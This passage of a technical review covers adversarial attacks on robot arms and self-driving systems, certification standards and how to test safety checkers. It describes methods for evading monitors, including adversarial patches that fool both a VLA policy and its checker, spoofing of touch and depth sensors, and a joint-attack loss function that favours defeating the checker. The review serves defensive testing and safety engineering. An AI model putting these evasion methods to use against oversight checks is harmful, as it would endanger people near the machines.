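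Wang and colleagues acknowledge the largest gap, which is that a patch produces no discrepancy if it changes only how the model perceives objects and not the arm's features. In the kitchen, such a patch might make the hand look like bare table while the arm appears where it should. They expect these patches to need detailed knowledge of the task and therefore to transfer poorly between tasks. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), which appeared in the same month, weakens that argument. Its attack places patches in relation to the objects in a task and optimises a single patch across tasks that require different movements. Such a patch may well disturb the arm's features too, in which case the check could detect it, but nobody has reported testing this.

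### Depth, touch and force

A separate depth sensor could close part of this gap if the checker used depth across the whole scene, not only where a network has found an object. The checker could treat every solid surface near the gripper as an obstacle unless it belongs to the arm or the target. The exception for the target is the weak point, because a patch could fool the colour-based network that identifies the target. For repetitive work, designers could avoid this by fixing in advance a zone where the arm may touch things and forbidding contact everywhere else.

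Not every depth measurement is independent of the colour image. Hu and colleagues' real robot used stereo cameras, which calculate depth by matching points between two images. A pattern designed to confuse the matching could falsify the depth as well. A sensor that times laser pulses would avoid this problem, but mirrors can mislead it and an attacker could spoof it by other means.

*PhantomTac* (2026) points out that a touch sensor measures contact and the distribution of force even where the gripper blocks the camera's view, while joint angles reveal little about what happens at the fingertips. But a touch sensor provides this evidence only after contact. For example, an arm might take 0.05 seconds to react and then brake at 5 metres per second squared, against a surface that pushes back with 10 newtons for each millimetre it is compressed. At 0.2 metres per second, the gripper travels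 14 mm after contact, and the force reaches about 140 newtons. At 0.05 metres per second, it travels less than 3 mm, and the force stays below 30 newtons. Touch can therefore limit the harm if something else already keeps the arm slow near people.

Touch sensors can also give false readings. In a simulation in *Phantom Force* (2026), electromagnetic interference made a sensor read almost zero while the gripper was holding an object with about 35 newtons of force. A controller that trusted the reading would squeeze harder and might crush the object. *GhostTac* (2026) describes an attack that falsifies touch readings without physical contact. The attacker can adjust the readings from moment to moment so that they stay plausible, so checking for sudden jumps or impossible values is unlikely to be enough to detect the attack.

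*GhostTac* suggests that the robot could test its sensors by acting. For example, if the touch sensor indicates that the fingers have lost their object, the controller could close them very slightly. Empty fingers would move closer together, changing their joint angles, while fingers holding something rigid would stay where they are. This is the same principle as the visual-proprioceptive check, with touch in place of the camera.

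An attacker normally needs different methods to fool a camera and a touch sensor, so the pair is more independent than two cameras filming the same table, though not completely independent. *PhantomTac* misleads magnetic touch sensors with passive (unpowered) magnetic tags that an attacker can leave in place. An attacker could plausibly hide such a tag behind a printed patch on the cup, and a single sticker might then falsify both measurements.

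## How are separated channels tested and certified?

Standards for industrial robots and road vehicles have detailed rules for keeping safety channels independent. These rules mainly address broken parts, software mistakes and sensors that perform poorly, and largely leave deliberate deception to separate security standards. A checker can therefore meet its safety standard without anyone having tried to fool it. Researchers could test whether a checker resists deception by having one attacker target both the policy and its checker, but few have, and most hardware trials are too small to establish a low failure rate.

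### Industrial robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of its main standard for factory robots in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), numbered ISO 10218-1, covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation. Both parts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public, so they do not cover household robots.

Many of the safety functions in the standard are checked action channels. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, while a device such as a light barrier can trigger a protective stop. Other functions limit the robot's speed, force or stopping distance. Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot slow down or stop early enough that it is never still moving when a person reaches it. The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has since mostly merged into Part 2. In simplified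 form, the required distance is

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*<sub>h</sub> and *v*<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the person and the robot, *T*<sub>r</sub> is the system's reaction time, *T*<sub>s</sub> is the robot's stopping time, and *B* is its braking distance. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions.

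Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 48 cm before the arm stops, and the arm covers 20 cm, so *S* is 68 cm before adding *C* and *Z*. An arm can't hand someone a cup while keeping this distance, so for such tasks designers instead limit its power and force so that contact does no harm.

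*Z* covers ordinary measurement error, not an attacker who makes a person appear a metre farther away.

ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023), now in its fourth edition, covers the electronics behind these functions. It grades safety functions from performance level a to e by how often they fail dangerously. Level d, for example, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard also sorts designs into five categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which designers usually achieve with two channels. Category 2 needs only one channel, but separate equipment must test it either at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or each time it is needed, fast enough to prevent harm.

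Two channels also need protection against common-cause failures, which designers score on a scale of 100 points. *Safety engineering guidelines*, from the component maker Festo, lists 15 points for physically separate signal paths and 20 for diversity. A design needs at least 65 points. According to ReeR Safety's *CCF evaluation for redundant architectures*, common causes plausibly account for 2% or less of the failures in a design with that score.

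That 2% concerns causes such as overvoltage, dirt and electrical interference. Festo's examples of diversity include using different physical principles, which would help against an adversarial patch, and using parts from different manufacturers. Two cameras from different manufacturers might therefore earn the 20 points even though one patch could fool both.

The German accident insurers' association DGUV points out in *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) that the new edition of the standard doesn't cover IT security, although security problems can affect safety functions, and that its software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. Designers must validate each safety function by analysis and at least a functional test. Such a test can show that the arm stops when somebody breaks a light beam, but not whether an attacker could blind the sensor. ISO (2026)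 has drafted a revision of Part 2 of the standard, with more guidance on proven components and on which faults designers may rule out.

One new annex is relevant to an attack from the previous section, which used electromagnetic interference to make a touch sensor read almost zero. For many systems, it lets designers show immunity to interference by collecting points for measures such as shielding, filters and fault detection. A two-channel system needs at least 280 points. These measures would probably make the attack harder, but the annex addresses interference in ordinary industrial use, whereas an attacker can tune a signal to a particular sensor.

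### Road vehicles

Car safety standards treat hazards separately according to their cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), Part 9 of the ISO 26262 series, deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that sends no image. It lets engineers split a demanding safety requirement between two elements, each developed to a lower level, if the two are sufficiently independent. To show independence, engineers have to rule out both cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other's, and common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes both fail. Embitel's *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262* contrasts this with "freedom from interference", which rules out only cascading failures. Two neural networks on separate computers could be free from interference and still both miss a pedestrian because of the same adversarial patch.

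A fooled camera may not count as a malfunction, since the camera and the network both work as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards from this kind of weakness, including in emergency braking systems. Its scope includes fog that hides a lorry but excludes cybersecurity threats, and it's unclear whether a printed patch counts as one. Whoever puts up the patch intends to deceive the car, but they do it by exploiting the kind of perception weakness the standard addresses, without breaking into the car's computers. A manufacturer's safety and security teams could easily each leave the problem to the other.

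ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adds guidance on poor outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. The table compares the five standards.

| Standard | Current edition | Main subject | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Third, February 2025 | Hazards from industrial robots | Cybersecurity, where it affects robot safety |
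| ISO 13849-1 | Fourth, April 2023 | Safety controls of machines | IT security outside its scope |
| ISO 26262-9 | Second, December 2018 | Malfunctions of vehicle electronics | References to cybersecurity across the series |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Weak specifications and performance | Cybersecurity threats outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Errors and poor outputs of vehicle AI | Not listed in its scope |

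ISO has marked all three vehicle documents for revision and has already drafted a third edition of the software part of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*.

It would be useful to apply the search for common causes to perception. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) proposes this for self-driving cars, extending the analysis of dependent failures beyond faults to the technical shortcomings of sensors and algorithms. Engineers would then have to check whether one scene could mislead both channels. A scene containing an adversarial patch is an extreme case.

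Certification can also restrict the checker's design. Bansal and colleagues state that safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using machine-learning outputs that nobody can verify. Synergistic Simplex uses such outputs when its safety layer relies on learned lane detection. Its designers would have to persuade a certifier that their conditions on how faults spread justify an exception.

Rules on automatic emergency braking specify results on a test track and leave the design to the manufacturer. The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, as issued in 2024, requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also includes tests for needless braking, such as one in which the car drives over a steel plate. It doesn't require a second, independent sensor or a test with deliberate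 attempts to deceive the car.

### Fault injection, proof, simulation and hardware

Engineers can test a checker through fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose instead of waiting for a rare one. Perception Simplex did this by deleting a vehicle from the self-driving software's detections. But the deletion left the LiDAR data intact, so the test couldn't show whether something that hides a vehicle from the software would also hide it from the safety layer.

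A formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including attacks that nobody has thought of. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof about an emergency braking system that combines a learned controller with a model of the car. Such a proof applies to a real car only to the extent that the model matches it. Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot strayed too far because its model left out effects such as wheel slip. Mathematics also cannot establish that an attacker is unable to reach a trusted sensor, so engineers have to justify that from the hardware and its surroundings.

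Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, including ones that would injure a real person. Researchers can also restart from the same state with the checker on and off to see exactly what it changed. However, a simulated patch may look different when printed, and a simulator that leaves out motor delays makes the checker look faster than it is.

Hardware trials include delays, glare and printing errors. A dummy hand with a force sensor can stand in for a person. These trials are slow and expensive, so researchers usually run few.

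Testers using any method have to choose which situations to cover. Some measure how many of a network's artificial neurons their tests activate, but Zheng and colleagues consider this weak evidence that a whole system is safe. They recommend covering combinations of objects and events, and concentrating on situations near the limits of what each component can handle. For a kitchen robot, that would mean many tests with a hand about 10 cm from the gripper and few with an empty table.

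### One attacker against both channels

Suppose a team wants to test an arm whose checker should keep the gripper 10 cm from a person's hand. They should first run it without an attack, to find out how often it completes its task and how often the checker stops it for no reason. They can then test three attacks:

- An attack on the policy: the attacker designs a patch that drives the arm towards the hand, and the team runs it with the checker off and then on.
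- An attack on the checker: the policy receives clean images, while the attacker tries to hide a real hand from the checker or make it detect a false one.
- An attack on both: one attacker, who knows how the policy and the checker work, optimises a patch or object against the complete system.

Attacking the policy and the checker separately can miss a common cause of failure. Suppose that, with the checker on, a patch designed against the policy alone breaks the 10 cm rule in 2% of runs, while a patch designed against both breaks it in 60%. The 2% figure then understates the risk from an attacker who is also trying to defeat the checker.

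The attacker needs a score for the joint attack. A natural choice is the smallest safety margin during a run:

*L*(*P*) = min<sub>t</sub> *c*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *P* is the patch, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the true state at time *t*, and *c* is the distance from gripper to hand minus 10 cm. The robot carries out only the actions that the checker permits. If a patch misleads the policy but the checker still stops the arm in time, *L* stays positive, so the search favours patches that defeat both. The search can compare pairs of runs with slightly different patterns, as Yang and colleagues did for their patterned ball. To test whether an attacker can make the robot unusable, the team can repeat the search, scoring each patch by the number of needless stops it causes.

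The tests have to run in closed loop because a detection rate for single images doesn't show whether misses occur in a row. The visual-proprioceptive check detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA. If the missed 2.2% occurred at random, three misses in a row would happen only about once in 94,000 sets of three. If they all came from one camera angle, the check might miss every attacked image while the arm was in that position. At six images a second, a gripper moving at half a metre per second would travel 25 cm during three misses.

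For each run, the team should record whether the arm completed the task, how close it came to the hand and how hard it touched anything. The team also needs to count needless stops per hour of normal work.

The team should compare detection delay with the time available. A warning after 0.5 seconds is useless if the gripper reaches the hand in 0.4 seconds. The team should measure recovery separately, because Wu and colleagues found that the harm can outlast the patch. It should also record whether the arm can resume after a stop or someone has to reset it.

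### How many trials are enough?

On a real arm, the visual-proprioceptive check detected the attack in all 20 trials. If its true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the probability of 20 detections in a row is (1 − *m*)<sup>20</sup>. The largest miss rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. For *n* trials without a miss, it is

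*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 20 trials, it comes to 13.9%, so the check might miss about one attack in seven.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 trials if none fails and 473 if one does.

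The trials also have to be independent. A hundred images from one run don't count as 100 trials, since they show nearly the same scene. For the same reason, the 100,000 sampled trajectories in the GUARDIAN study can't support a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 against other attacks. Running 300 trials with one patch gives a good estimate of the failure rate for that patch but little evidence about other patches. A team needs to test many separately optimised patches, and even then the result applies only to attackers who use similar methods and effort.

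Trials alone can't establish failure rates as low as machine safety standards require. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 million hours without one, or about 340 years of continuous operation. So they calculate the rate from component lifetimes, the share of faults the system detects and how well it is protected against failures with a common cause. This works for relays and valves, which wear out at measurable rates. Nobody has a comparable rate for how often an attacker will find an adversarial patch that works, so the calculation can't include it.

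### How published designs compare

The table compares some designs from earlier sections with this protocol. It includes the visual-proprioceptive check, although that check edits the policy's images rather than blocking its actions.

| Design | Attack or fault on the policy's side | Attack on the checker | One adaptive attacker against both | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex (Bansal and colleagues) | Missed obstacles | None | No | Simulation |
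| Rover with a LiDAR monitor (Nesti and colleagues) | Doubled speed commands | None | No | Real rover |
| GUARDIAN (Rober and colleagues) | Optimised change to the image | Same image | None reported, but the proof covers any change within its limit | Simulation |
| Secure Safety Filter (Tan and colleagues) | False position readings | Same readings | No, four fixed patterns | Simulation and real drone |
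| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | None | None | No | Simulation |
| Visual-proprioceptive check (Wang and colleagues) | Optimised patches | Patches designed to avoid detection | Yes, with one family of attack | Simulation, plus ordinary patches on a real arm |
| Simplex monitor (Al-Eryani) | Rising load on the network | False readings that hide the rise | Yes | Simulated phone network |

None of these studies set one adaptive attacker against both a VLA model and a separate checker that can stop the arm. Wang and colleagues came closest on a robot. Al-Eryani tested a joint attack on a monitor, but in a system without cameras. Nesti and colleagues leave defences against adversarial inputs to future work. A gap in the table doesn't mean a design would fail.

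### What nobody can yet verify

In their research agenda of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues ask how engineers could certify machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks on which VLA models build. They think fully proving such a model safe is a remote technical prospect. For many open-ended tasks, it's difficult even to specify correct behaviour. An instruction to keep "a safe distance", for example, is precise only once somebody decides how the distance depends on speed, uncertainty and surroundings.

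One proposal is to verify smaller parts of the system. Foundation models would turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, and each component would have a contract that states its assumptions and what it should deliver. A perception module's contract might require it to locate a hand to within 3 cm in normal lighting. If the planner can tolerate an error of 4 cm, the two contracts are compatible. In darkness, the module should report that the hand's position is unknown. A Simplex system would limit what the learned controller may do while the machine runs.

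A correct proof about the planner doesn't help if the system description it relies on omits the robot's hand. Zheng and colleagues count this mismatch between description and reality among their main open problems, and they expect engineers to still need tests where they can't prove that the two match. They also note that a monitor can't observe every property engineers might prove, because some depend on hidden states or future events. Tests can help engineers set the threshold at which a monitor intervenes, but they can't guarantee that the threshold will always work.

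Another unsolved problem is how to combine different kinds of evidence. A proof about the fallback controller, a failure rate from simulation and 20 hardware trials each rest on different assumptions, and in the agenda the team warns against merging them into one confidence score. An update to the model can also invalidate some of the evidence. The team hopes clear contracts would let engineers repeat only the affected tests and proofs, but engineers would need to know which results depend on which assumptions.

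Language models could help by drafting specifications and proofs for independent software to check. The software can confirm that a proof is valid, but the proof may still concern the wrong requirement. If the specification covers a person's hand but not their face, the robot can satisfy it and still hurt them.

Zheng and colleagues propose that foundation models assist with perception and planning without directly controlling the machine. This fits VLA models poorly because they output the robot's movements.

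The agenda also deals mostly with uncertainty and changing conditions rather than attackers. A contract could include the assumption that nobody has altered the scene, but the monitor would then have to detect when that assumption fails.
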